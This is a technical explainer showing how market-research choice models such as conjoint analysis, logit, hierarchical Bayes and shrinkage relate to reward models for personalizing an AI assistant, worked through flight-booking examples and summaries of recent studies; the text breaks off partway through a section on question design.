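# Consumer preference measurement as a way to personalize robot and AI assistant objectives

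## Conjoint analysis and reward learning

Conjoint analysis is a family of survey methods for estimating how much each feature of a product matters to people. Market researchers show respondents descriptions of whole products, vary the features from one description to the next, and use the respondents' judgments to estimate the weight each feature carried. Firms use the results to set prices and forecast demand for products that nobody sells yet. Reward learning is a branch of machine learning with the closely related task of inferring from human feedback which outcomes people prefer, so that a robot or a language model can pursue them.

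An AI assistant that acts for one owner must estimate what that owner wants, usually from only a handful of their choices. Market researchers have worked with short series of choices for decades, and the formula they use most is the same one engineers use to train language models on human feedback.

### An assistant that books flights

Suppose an assistant books flights for its owner. A conjoint analyst would describe each flight by its *attributes* (price, layover, departure time), each of which can take several *levels* (a layover of one hour or of four). Each level adds to or subtracts from the owner's utility, a number that stands for how much the owner likes the flight as a whole. The amount that a level contributes is its *part-worth*. Say this owner's utility falls by 1.0 for every $100 of price, by 0.5 for every hour of layover, and by 0.8 if the flight leaves before 7 a.m. The assistant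 finds two flights:

| Attribute | Flight A | Part-worth | Flight B | Part-worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $300 | −3.0 | $200 | −2.0 |
| Layover | 1 hour | −0.5 | 4 hours | −2.0 |
| Departure | after 7 a.m. | 0 | before 7 a.m. | −0.8 |
| Utility | | −3.5 | | −4.8 |

Flight A's utility is 1.3 higher. Units of utility mean nothing by themselves, but price converts them into money. An extra hour of layover lowers the owner's utility by 0.5, and an extra $100 in price lowers it by 1.0, so the owner would pay at most $50 to shorten a layover by an hour. That maximum is the owner's *willingness to pay*. By the same arithmetic, avoiding an early departure is worth $80. Flight B's extra inconvenience is therefore equivalent to $230, but the flight saves only $100. It would have to cost $70 for the owner to be indifferent between the two.

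*Preference Measurement*, a chapter of an online marketing textbook, gives two reasons not to simply ask the owner what an hour is worth. People who rate attributes one at a time tend to call all of them important, and people who name a price directly tend to name one that is too low, partly because they don't want to seem insensitive to price. Choosing between whole flights makes the owner show how they trade time against money.

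A weakness of the method is that somebody first has to pick the attributes. If the owner cares about legroom and nobody listed it, asking more questions about layovers won't reveal that. In *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis* (2010), Louviere, Flynn and Carson report that researchers have no accepted standard for choosing attributes or setting their levels. The number of levels can also distort the results, because an attribute tends to look more important when the analyst splits it into more of them.

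### The logit model

Real owners do not always pick the option with the higher utility, so analysts need a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. The *logit model* is the usual one:

P(A) = exp(U(A)) / (exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B)))

Here U(A) and U(B) are the utilities of the two flights, and each additional option adds a term to the denominator. For the flights above, exp(−3.5) is about 0.0302 and exp(−4.8) is about 0.0082. Dividing 0.0302 by their sum gives 0.79, so the model predicts a 79% chance that the owner chooses A.

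The exponentials come from random utility theory, which splits the utility of each option into a part explained by its attributes and a random part that covers everything else, such as the owner's mood or a bad memory of the airline. The owner picks the option with the larger total, so they pick flight A unless the random parts favour B by more than 1.3. If the random parts are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution (a bell curve that leans slightly to one side), the formula above gives the exact chance that the owner picks A.

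One assumption that matters a good deal for a flight assistant is that part-worths add up. A four-hour layover may well be worse after a 5 a.m. start than after a late breakfast, and an additive model cannot represent that. Louviere and colleagues criticize most published conjoint studies for being unable to test for such interactions because, to limit the number of questions, they show respondents too few combinations of levels. They add that wrongly assuming additivity can make estimates of willingness to pay very inaccurate.

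The other assumption is independence, and it fails when two options resemble each other. Suppose the airline lists flight A a second time, under a partner's flight number and at the same price. Nobody who preferred B has a reason to switch, but B's chance in the logit model falls from 21% to 12%. This happens because the model keeps the odds of A over B fixed at about 3.7 to 1 and gives the duplicate the same odds over B. The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out this problem in 1960, and later versions of the model relax the assumption.

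Under this model, choices cannot distinguish an owner with strong preferences from one who is merely very consistent. If every part-worth in the example doubles, the owner still trades an hour for $50, but the chance of choosing A rises to 93%, just as it could if the owner chose more consistently. Willingness to pay is safer to compare between people than raw part-worths because it is a ratio, so the doubling cancels out.

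*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' paper for that year's economics prize, traces the model to work in psychology by Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959. They took choice itself to be probabilistic, so the same person facing the same options may choose differently on different occasions. In 1974 McFadden derived the logit formula from an economic theory of how a population chooses. In his version each person's choice is fully determined, and the randomness represents what the analyst does not know about the people in the sample.

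Conjoint analysis was a separate tradition at this point, in which respondents mostly ranked or rated products. Louviere and Woodworth's *Design and Analysis of Simulated Consumer Choice or Allocation Experiments* (1983) joined the two by showing how to estimate conjoint-style weights from choices with the logit model. Most of their examples used data pooled over many people, and they offered only "limited external validity evidence", meaning limited evidence that the results hold outside the survey. In the resulting method, which marketers call *choice-based conjoint* (CBC), respondents pick one option from each of a series of small sets. It is now the commercial default. Economists call it a "discrete choice experiment", and Louviere, Flynn and Carson think the marketers' name is a mistake, with some historical justification, because older conjoint analysis grew out of a mathematical theory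 of rankings that had no account of error.

### How reward models learn from comparisons

In machine learning, a *reward function* assigns a score to each outcome, and an AI system trains or plans to get high scores. Writing a good one by hand is hard. Engineers therefore often train a *reward model*, a function that predicts how much people will like an outcome, on comparisons that people have made. For language models the procedure runs roughly as follows:

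1. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.
2. The reward model, typically a neural network, gives each response a score.
3. A formula converts the two scores into a probability that the labeller picks the first response.
4. Training adjusts the network so that the picks which labellers actually made become as probable as possible.

Engineers then use the reward model to train the language model, rewarding it for high-scoring responses and penalising it for diverging too far from the original model.

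The formula in the third step is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. With r(A) and r(B) for the two scores, it reads:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The Bradley-Terry model is the logit model with two options. Writing r for U in the logit formula from the flight example and dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), which is the Bradley-Terry expression. Putting in flight A's lead of 1.3 over flight B gives 79% again. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for language models from the same random utilities with the same Gumbel errors. Koyejo notes in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford course slides, that what choice modellers call utility is called reward in reinforcement learning.

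In training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the owner picked. In the same example, the model gave A 79%, so the penalty is 0.24 if the owner picks A and 1.54 if the owner picks B. Training shifts the scores much more in the second case. Marketers who fit a logit model by maximum likelihood minimise the same quantity. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so both fields have to fix one option's score by convention.

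A single comparison carries limited information. If the owner takes A over B and never errs, the assistant learns that three hours of layover plus an early start bother this owner more than $100 does. It doesn't learn whether the layover or the early start was the main reason. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe this geometrically. When the reward is a weighted sum, each comparison divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. They also extend the logit formula well beyond comparisons. When someone switches a robot off, for example, the robot can treat this as a choice between two trajectories, stopping and continuing. But the robot has to guess what other options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess leads to wrong inferences about the reward.

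*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) applies discrete choice models from economics and marketing to language-model training, so that a labeller can pick the best of several responses or rank the top few. Pairwise comparison is a special case of this approach.

The main technical difference between conjoint models and reward models is what their scores depend on. A conjoint model uses a short list of named attributes, so anyone can read off, for example, that travelers would pay $50 to avoid an hour of layover. A reward model takes in raw text or robot movements and returns a single number. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training from human feedback, Lambert objects that this number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste with the labeller's culture and the layout of the screen. Lambert also argues that the axioms justifying a single utility number mostly fail for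 these data, because preferences change over time and depend on framing. This second objection also applies to conjoint analysis, where naming the attributes makes a bad estimate easier to spot but does not make preferences stable.

### Stated and revealed preferences

The logit formula applies equally well to real purchases and survey answers, but economists have long distinguished between the two. *Revealed preferences* come from choices that have consequences for the person choosing, while *stated preferences* come from what people say in words or ratings, or from choices that have no consequences for them. The owner reveals a preference by choosing flight A and receiving a ticket, and states preferences by filling in a page of travel settings. Most of the comparisons used to train reward models are also stated preferences, since a labeller who picks the better of two responses is seldom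 affected by the choice.

Koyejo instead separates revealed from stated preferences by method, treating observational data as revealed and experimental data as stated, so an experimental choice that costs the participant real money would count as stated. For an assistant, whether a choice has consequences seems the more useful criterion, because the assistant's own choices will have consequences.

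Revealed preferences are appealing, but they cover only situations the owner has faced. An owner who has never been offered a 6 a.m. flight, for example, has revealed nothing about early departures. A survey can cover such situations, but its results may suffer from hypothetical bias, meaning that people choose differently when their choices have no consequences than when somebody will carry them out.

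### Many travellers or one owner

Researchers have already built something close to the flight assistant. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) uses a game in which a user describes the flight they want, and the assistant has to learn enough from the description to choose well from later menus. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) have the assistant learn from the user's choices instead of descriptions. The assistant sees a simulated user pick one of three flights, five times, with departure time, duration, stops and price as the attributes. There are 624 possible users, each with a fixed set of weights on these attributes.

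A program began by treating all 624 possible sets of user weights as equally likely and updated by Bayes' rule. It predicted 58% of new choices after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing. Off-the-shelf language models from 2024 and 2025 predicted between 37% and 58% by the end, and most barely improved after the first round. van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, report that such models often used rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Training three small models to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses raised their accuracy from 37% or 38% to between 68% and 76%. This worked better than training them on the users' true choices. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, later found a plausible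 reason inside one of the models. Imitation had given it a more accurate internal estimate of the user's weights and a better way of turning that estimate into a recommendation.

When 500 real people replaced the simulated users, every assistant that had done well did worse, including the Bayesian program, because people's choices did not always match the preferences they had stated minutes before. (Both measures are stated preferences in the sense above, because people made these choices in a study.) The untrained language models now did well from the start, because most people do like cheap flights and a guess based on people in general was often right, but they still learned nothing from round to round.

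A marketer often needs only a good guess about people in general. The 79% for flight A could mean that 79 travellers in 100 always prefer A and the other 21 always prefer B, which is how McFadden reads the formula. It could also mean, as Luce would read it, that every traveller leans towards A but picks B about one time in five. An airline that wants to know how many seats it will sell can ignore the distinction, but an assistant can't. If it always books A, it fails about one owner in five on every trip under McFadden's reading, but serves all owners reasonably well under Luce's.

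McFadden's best-known forecast shows that a model can predict total demand accurately while misjudging people's preferences. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, fitted a logit model and predicted 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent, because they had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. An assistant that made the same errors would plan longer walks than its user wanted.

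An assistant that serves one person also repeats its errors about that person. Suppose it estimates that its owner would pay $20 to avoid an hour of layover, when the true figure is $50. It will accept three extra hours to save $100, leaving the owner $50 worse off each time the offer comes up. In a forecast for a thousand travellers, overestimates for some may cancel underestimates for others.

An assistant that books travel for one owner can collect more data than a survey, because a respondent answers only a few questions, while every new booking adds a revealed choice. But the owner chooses only from options the assistant selected. If it leaves out early flights because it has inferred that the owner dislikes them, the owner's bookings can never correct that inference.

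Neither field initially focused on individuals. Koyejo notes that most machine-learning applications pool data across people, and in 2008 Louviere, Street and colleagues wrote that most researchers thought a choice model for one decision maker would require a great many questions. Marketers now rely on hierarchical Bayes, which uses other people's data to fill gaps in one person's answers. Their studies have also measured how well survey choices predict later purchases and how much answers change when real money is at stake. Nearly all of that evidence comes from forecasting what many people will buy. It is unclear how much of it still holds when an assistant has one owner and acts repeatedly on its estimate of that person's preferences.

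## Estimating one owner's preferences from few choices

Four bookings alone are too few to estimate an owner's part-worths. If the owner paid more for the shorter layover all four times, the maximum likelihood estimate of their aversion to layover time is infinite, because raising that weight always makes the four choices more probable. The assistant could use the average traveller's part-worths instead, but then it would treat every owner alike. Hierarchical Bayes combines the average with the owner's own choices, giving the owner's choices more weight as they accumulate.

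### Hierarchical Bayes

The version that marketers normally use makes three assumptions:

1. Across the population, part-worths follow a normal distribution (a bell curve, here in several dimensions). Its mean μ holds the average part-worths. Its covariance matrix Σ records how much people vary on each attribute and which tastes tend to go together.
2. Each person i has their own list of part-worths β_i, which is a random draw from that distribution.
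3. Each person chooses by the logit model, and person i's utility for an option with attribute levels x_j is β_i·x_j.

The analyst adds a vague prior distribution for μ and Σ. Bayes' rule then gives the joint posterior, which says how probable each combination of values for the unknowns is, given everybody's choices:

p(β_1, …, β_N, μ, Σ | choices) ∝ p(μ, Σ) × ∏_i [ p(β_i | μ, Σ) × ∏_t P(y_it | β_i) ]

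Here y_it is the option that person i picked in question t. The term p(β_i | μ, Σ) is small if the part-worths β_i would be unusual in this population, and the choice probabilities are small if β_i fits the person's answers badly. The most probable part-worths are a compromise between fitting the answers and being typical of the population.

No simple formula describes this distribution, so software draws samples from it. A common algorithm repeats three steps many thousands of times:

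- Holding everyone's part-worths fixed, draw a new μ close to their average.
- Draw a new Σ that matches how widely the part-worths spread around μ.
- For each person, propose a small random change to β_i. If the change raises the product of the two terms above, accept it. If it lowers the product by, say, a third, accept it two times in three.

After discarding the early rounds, the analyst averages the remaining draws of β_i to estimate person i's preferences. The spread of those draws shows how uncertain the estimate is. Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint*, published a free R and Stan script for this kind of estimation. The script also handles adaptive surveys, for which analysts previously relied on one company's subscription software.

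For a new owner, an assistant could keep μ and Σ from earlier owners and sample only that owner's part-worths. The covariances in Σ would let it use choices about one attribute to estimate preferences about another. If people who dislike layovers also tend to dislike early starts, a choice that reveals an aversion to layovers also raises the estimated aversion to early starts, even before the owner has faced one.

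### Shrinkage and the unusual owner

Shrinkage is the pull of an individual's estimate towards the population average. It is easiest to see with one attribute and normal distributions throughout. Suppose that aversion to an hour of layover has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 in the population, and that one owner's choices, taken alone, suggest 1.5. The combined estimate is

0.5 + w × (1.5 − 0.5), where w = 0.25 / (0.25 + sampling variance)

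The sampling variance measures how much the owner's own figure would vary if they answered a new set of questions. If this variance is 1.0, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.7. With five times the data, the variance drops to 0.2, w rises to 0.56, and the estimate is about 1.06.

To put that in terms of choices, suppose the assistant already has the other weights and offers pairs of evenly matched flights whose layovers differ by an hour. A sampling variance of 1.0 then corresponds to roughly four choices, and 0.2 to roughly twenty. (The normal approximation is crude with only four.)

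Most owners whose four choices suggest an aversion of 1.5 have more ordinary tastes and happened to make unusual choices, so 0.7 is the right guess for that group on average. But about one traveller in 44 in this population does have an aversion of 1.5 or higher. The table gives the expected squared error of three estimation methods, first averaged over all owners and then for an owner whose true aversion is 1.5.

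| Estimate based on | 4 choices, all owners | 4 choices, unusual owner | 20 choices, all owners | 20 choices, unusual owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's choices alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Population average alone | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Both, with shrinkage | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

After four choices, shrinkage helps even the unusual owner, because an estimate from four choices alone is very noisy. After twenty, it makes this owner's estimate slightly worse but still helps most people. For the typical owner, four choices reduce the expected squared error only from 0.25 to 0.20, so at that stage the assistant is mostly acting on what other people want.

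Squared error doesn't show the direction of mistakes, and the mistakes about an unusual owner nearly all go the same way. If price has a weight of 1.0 per $100, this owner would pay $150 to avoid an hour's layover, but after four choices the assistant's estimate averages $70. The assistant will therefore typically add an hour of layover to save $100. After twenty choices the average estimate is $106, and the assistant will usually reject that trade.

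Asking more questions can help, but it has limits. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues found that long surveys with a fixed set of questions did not necessarily predict purchases best.

The assumed population distribution can also have the wrong shape. Suppose that half of travellers are on business and hate layovers, while the other half are on holiday and hardly mind them. A single normal distribution peaks between the two groups, where there are few travellers, and pulls the estimates for both groups towards that peak. Analysts can use a mixture of several normal distributions instead, but this gives them more parameters to estimate.

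### Strong preferences and consistent answers

Strong preferences and consistent answers look alike in the logit model because the random part of utility has a scale of its own. Call it s, and write V(A) for the part of A's utility that its attributes explain. The logit formula for two flights is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B)) / s))

Only the ratio of V to s affects the choice probabilities. Analysts set s to 1 by convention, so each part-worth they report is the person's actual part-worth divided by that person's noise level (s).

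Within one owner this usually does no harm, since s cancels out of willingness to pay and out of the ranking of flights. It can bias the estimates when hierarchical Bayes compares the owner with other people. For example, an owner might value an hour at $50, as the average traveller does, but choose three times as consistently. This owner's choices suggest a price weight of 3.0 per $100 and a layover weight of 1.5 per hour, where the population means are 1.0 and 0.5. Suppose that both weights have a population variance of 0.25, and that the sampling variances are 0.2 for price and 1.0 for layovers. If the model shrinks each weight separately, price comes out at 2.11 and layover at 0.70, which values an hour at $33. This is a third too low because the model attributes the owner's larger weights to unusual tastes rather than to more consistent choices.

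A covariance matrix Σ reduces this error because people who choose consistently have larger weights on every attribute, and Σ reflects that. Analysts can also describe the population by its dollar values per attribute and give each person a separate consistency parameter.

Knowing s would also help the assistant decide when to ask the owner what they want. If an owner has split their choices evenly between two kinds of flight, they may not care which they get, or they may care a good deal but have been answering in a hurry. The assistant should just book a flight in the first case and ask in the second, but it can't tell the two apart from the choices alone.

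### Personalized reward models

In 2025 and 2026 several groups built reward models for language models that resemble hierarchical Bayes in structure. They write the score that user i gives to response y to prompt x as a weighted sum:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

The features φ replace conjoint attributes, but a neural network learns them from many people's comparisons and nobody has to name them. The weights λ_i are the user's part-worths. Once the features are fixed, finding a new user's weights from a few comparisons is an ordinary logit problem for one person. The methods differ in how they use other people's data to estimate the weights, and in whether they track how uncertain the estimates are.

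Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, choose the weights that maximize the fit to the user's answers minus a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This is equivalent to assuming that weights across the population are normally distributed around zero. The method therefore shrinks its estimates towards a user who is indifferent to everything, whereas hierarchical Bayes would shrink them towards the average user. It uses the uncertainty in the weights to pick the next question, then scores responses with the single best estimate.

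Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, also keep only a point estimate, which they obtain by logistic regression. Their main finding is that personalization worked only when the features were learned from data that identified the raters. When they took an ordinary reward model, trained without any record of who made each comparison, and refitted its last layer to each new user, it did no better than the unmodified model. This is presumably because a model that isn't trained to distinguish between people doesn't learn the features on which they disagree.

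*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to keeping a posterior. A network turns each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution over the user's position in a space of tastes. The method then combines these distributions, weighting each by one over its variance, as in the shrinkage example. It represents the population with eight or twelve "preference bases", each standing for a common style such as conciseness or empathy. It reduces the user's combined distribution to a single list of weights on these bases, all positive and adding up to 1, based on how close the distribution lies to each base. The model therefore treats every user as a blend of common styles and cannot represent someone who dislikes all of them.

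| Method | What it keeps about the user | Test users | Result for new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorization (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Point estimate | Simulated by a language model | Personalized response won 83% of comparisons after 10 answers |
| | | 28 real volunteers | Won 67% against GPT-4o after 15 answers |
| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | Point estimate | 500 simulated | Predicted about 70% of choices after 10 answers |
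| Variational reward factorization (Lee and colleagues) | Distribution over position, then one set of weights | 1,000 simulated | Predicted 95.1% of choices after 9 answers (90.5% without personalization) |
| | | 623 real people | Predicted 61.6% of choices (60.2% without personalization) |

The simulated users' preferences are easier to estimate than real people's. Barreto and colleagues defined each user by whether they liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and the users always chose according to those preferences. Lee and colleagues simulated users by blending ten existing reward models, which is close to what their method assumes about people. With real people who had rated chatbot responses for the PRISM dataset, the gain from personalization was 1.4 percentage points.

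The 67% in the volunteer study has a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%, so the volunteers very probably did prefer the personalized responses. But Shenfeld and colleagues compared those responses only with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. If, for example, most of the 28 volunteers liked shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, a single adjustment for everybody would have won many of the same comparisons. Giving each volunteer responses based on somebody else's weights would have shown how much of the gain came from personalization.

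Lee and colleagues also ran reward factorization on their simulated users. When those users' tastes were most diverse, it predicted 94.4% of choices for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new users, below the 90.5% of a model without personalization. Nine answers seem to have moved the weights away from the average user's without making them accurate. Shrinking the weights towards zero does not prevent this, but shrinking them towards the population mean might have.

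If utility is a weighted sum and the assistant books the flight with the highest expected utility, it needs only the average of the posterior, because the spread of the weights doesn't affect expected utility. The spread matters when the assistant has to decide whether to book or ask first, since it then needs probabilities that match how often it is right. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues reduced the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7, but the comparison was with an unpersonalized model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tracking uncertainty. Replacing the weighting by variance with a plain average was a better test of that, and it lowered accuracy for new PRISM users from 61.6% to 60.6%.

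A simpler approach to personalization is to paste the user's past comparisons into a language model's prompt. Barreto and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and neither did better than chance on their simulated users. Those are 2024 models, but in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a related fault in small models they had trained specifically to use such histories. When they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history, so that it described a user with the opposite tastes, about 86% of the models' correct predictions stayed the same on average. The histories did improve accuracy on the training data, so the models were using something in them, perhaps the topics of past questions, but they made little use of the choices.

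Wang and colleagues propose using each comparison to adjust some of the model's weights. These weights start from values shared across users, and each comparison moves them a fixed step towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Swapping the labels therefore exactly reverses the adjustment, and 78% of correct predictions changed when they tried it. On one set of simulated users, the method predicted 75% of choices, compared with 53% for pasting the history into the prompt. The shared starting point works a little like a population mean, since the weights for a user with few comparisons stay close to it. But the engineer picks the step size, whereas in hierarchical Bayes the data on how much people differ determine how far each answer moves the estimate.

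### Whose choices the training data must include

All these methods learn their features from earlier users, so it matters who those users were. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can stray from its error on people in general. With m raters who make n comparisons each, and leaving out smaller terms, the bound is proportional to

√((W/n + B) / m)

W is how much the model's error varies from one comparison to the next for the same rater, and B is how much its average error varies between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the W term, so reducing B/m requires recruiting more people. If W and B are equal and there are 10,000 comparisons in total, 1,000 raters making 10 each give a bound about three times tighter than 100 raters making 100 each. For a fixed total, the bound is tightest with one comparison per rater, but a personalized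 model also needs enough answers from each person to estimate that person's weights.

Having many raters is not enough if they are all alike. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) proves how users' diversity affects regret, the total reward they lose when the system does not give them their best response. Roughly, the users' weights must together cover every direction in feature space in which a mistake could change some user's best response. If they do, a simple learner that always acts on its current best fit keeps total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If they don't, then for every learner in a broad class there are cases in which regret keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

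If none of an airline's test customers cares about legroom, their choices cannot show a model how to score it. The proof assumes that each user's best response beats the runner-up by a clear margin. Kang tested the result only in simulation, with ten users in the main experiment. The result also concerns a fixed group of users who all give feedback. The guarantee does not cover a new owner who cares about something none of the earlier users cared about, however diverse those users were in other ways.

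Leaving out a feature the owner cares about causes a similar problem to the one unusual owners face in hierarchical Bayes, but a worse one. Hierarchical Bayes shrinks an unusual owner's estimates toward the population average, but this effect weakens as the owner answers more questions. If a feature is missing, more answers can only make the estimates of the wrong weights more precise.

### What happens when a model ignores the differences

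Standard training of language models on human feedback fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons. In the notation above, this amounts to setting Σ to zero. Economists' alternative is the *mixed logit* model, which averages the logit formula over a distribution f of part-worths:

P(A) = ∫ P(A | β) f(β) dβ

Hierarchical Bayes is one way to estimate a mixed logit model. Mixed logit also corrects the error about duplicate flights. If 79% of travellers always take flight A and the rest always take B, listing A twice splits A's customers between the two listings, and B's share stays at 21%.

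*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) applies a restricted mixed logit to language-model training. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO multiplies the difference between two responses' scores by a constant before converting it into a probability. MixDPO makes that multiplier random and learns its distribution from the data. The model assumes that people agree on which response is better and differ only in how strongly they prefer it, so the method does not personalize anything.

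The multiplier still changed the results considerably, sometimes for the worse. After ordinary DPO on PRISM, a small model called Pythia-2.8B won 51% of comparisons against its starting version. It won 62% when the multiplier followed a gamma distribution. GPT-4-Turbo judged the comparisons. On a more uniform dataset from Anthropic, the gamma version reduced the win rate from 69% to 58%, while a log-normal distribution raised it to 72%. An analyst who uses mixed logit has to choose the distribution's shape, and here that choice mattered more than whether to use the method at all.

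Imai and colleagues interpret the spread of the multiplier as a measure of how much preference strength varies in a dataset. But the multiplier enters the formula exactly where 1/s does, so raters who differ only in how carefully they answer would produce the same spread. Detecting the spread also requires pairs with different utility gaps. If half of a group has a multiplier of 0.5 and the other half has 2, then on a pair with a utility gap of 1.3 the group picks the better option 79% of the time, the same as if everyone had a multiplier of 1. At a gap of 3, the mixed group picks the better option 91% of the time, compared with 95% if everyone had a multiplier of 1.

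*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that when people's preferences differ, a single model fitted to their pooled choices generally does not estimate their average utility. Suppose 70% of people prefer option 1 to option 0 by one unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer option 0 by ten units. Option 1 is worse on average by 2.3 units, but people choose it about 51% of the time, so the pooled model scores it higher. Making the minority's preference a hundred times stronger would barely change this result, because they already choose option 0 nearly every time.

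Aouad and colleagues also derive a general version for the case where the differences between options follow a normal distribution. The pooled estimate then points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's part-worths. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so the part-worths of more decisive people count less. Someone who picks an option half the time has a variance of 0.25 on that question, while someone who picks it 93% of the time has a variance of 0.065.

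Their remedy is to train the model to predict as many choices correctly as possible, ignoring the probability it assigns to each. This recovers the direction of the average part-worths if tastes are distributed symmetrically around the average. They tested it on 200 "digital twins", language-model simulations of real people based on long surveys. The angle between the estimated and true average part-worths fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons in which the two favored different options fell from 12% to 8%. The remedy would not help in the 70/30 example, where tastes are far from symmetrical and the model would predict the most choices correctly by following the majority's tastes.

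These errors affect an assistant's starting estimate for a new owner, which is the population's part-worths until the owner has made some choices. If those part-worths come from a pooled model, they lean towards the tastes of people who answer inconsistently. The sign estimator cannot simply replace μ in hierarchical Bayes, because it recovers the direction of the average part-worths but not their size. The size is needed to calculate how far to shrink an owner's estimate.

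### Choosing the option with the highest score

Estimation errors get worse when an assistant compares many flights and books the one with the highest estimated utility. Suppose that 100 flights are equally good for the owner, and that the assistant's estimate for each has an independent, unbiased error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by about 2.5 on average, because it belongs to the flight whose utility was overestimated most. The excess is about 1.5 with ten flights and about 3.2 with a thousand. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

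If the flights really are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the assistant books. The inflated score does harm when it leads the assistant to do something like pay a fee to cancel an existing booking that looks worse. It also does harm when some scores are more reliable than others, because the assistant then favours the flights whose scores are least reliable.

Smith and Winkler showed that Bayesian shrinkage removes the bias, provided the prior is right. Suppose flights' true values to the owner have a variance of 1, and the errors also have a variance of 1. The top score among 100 flights then averages about 3.5 above the mean, while the true value of that flight averages about 1.8 above it. Shrinkage halves every score, so the assistant's estimate for that flight also averages about 1.8, and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the error variances differ. If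 one flight scores 2.0 with an error variance of 3 and another scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.5, shrinkage reduces the scores to 0.5 and 1.0, and the assistant books the second flight.

In practice the errors are not independent, because the assistant scores every flight with the same estimated part-worths. If it underestimates how much the owner dislikes layovers, it overrates every flight with a long layover. When there are only a few attributes, the chosen flight is usually overrated by less than it would be if the errors were independent. But the error is more systematic, since the search will keep finding cheap flights with long layovers. The correction uses the population distribution of part-worths as its prior, so it is wrong if that distribution is wrong or if the owner is unlike the people it was estimated from.

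Shrinkage does not correct for an attribute missing from the model. Suppose nobody measured refundability, which this owner would pay $80 for. Two flights are identical except that one costs $300 and is refundable, while the other costs $240 and is not. The assistant books the cheaper one, which saves $60 but leaves the owner $20 worse off. More data about prices and layovers would make it more confident in this choice. The error is also systematic, because airlines charge less for non-refundable tickets, so an assistant that looks for low prices will find them far more often than one that picks at random.

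Learning from real bookings can hide the problem. If the owner has regularly paid $60 more for refundable tickets, a model without that attribute will underestimate how much the owner minds high prices. It will still predict well as long as higher prices and refundability go together, but the assistant will be too willing to book an expensive ticket that is not refundable.

Reward models with learned features have an advantage because nobody has to list refundability in advance if the model takes the full fare conditions as input. The model still has to learn the feature from data in which refundability varied and some raters cared about it. An owner can also tell the assistant that they often have to cancel.

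## Choosing which questions to ask

After its owner has made four choices, an assistant still acts mostly on what other people want, so it matters which choices it asks for. If one flight is both cheaper and shorter than the other, nearly every owner picks it and the assistant learns almost nothing. Statisticians call choosing good questions *experimental design*, and machine-learning researchers call it *active learning* when a program picks each question based on earlier answers.

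### Fixed designs

In an ordinary CBC survey, the analyst writes all the questions in advance. Suppose flights cost $200 or $300, have a layover of one hour or four, and leave before or after 7 a.m. There are eight possible flights, and a simple design pairs each one with its opposite. The last column is for the owner in the first example, whose utility falls by 1.0 per $100, by 0.5 per hour of layover and by 0.8 for an early start.

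| Question | First flight | Second flight | Chance of picking the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200, 1 hour, after 7 | $300, 4 hours, before 7 | 96% |
| 2 | $300, 1 hour, after 7 | $200, 4 hours, before 7 | 79% |
| 3 | $200, 4 hours, after 7 | $300, 1 hour, before 7 | 57% |
| 4 | $200, 1 hour, before 7 | $300, 4 hours, after 7 | 85% |

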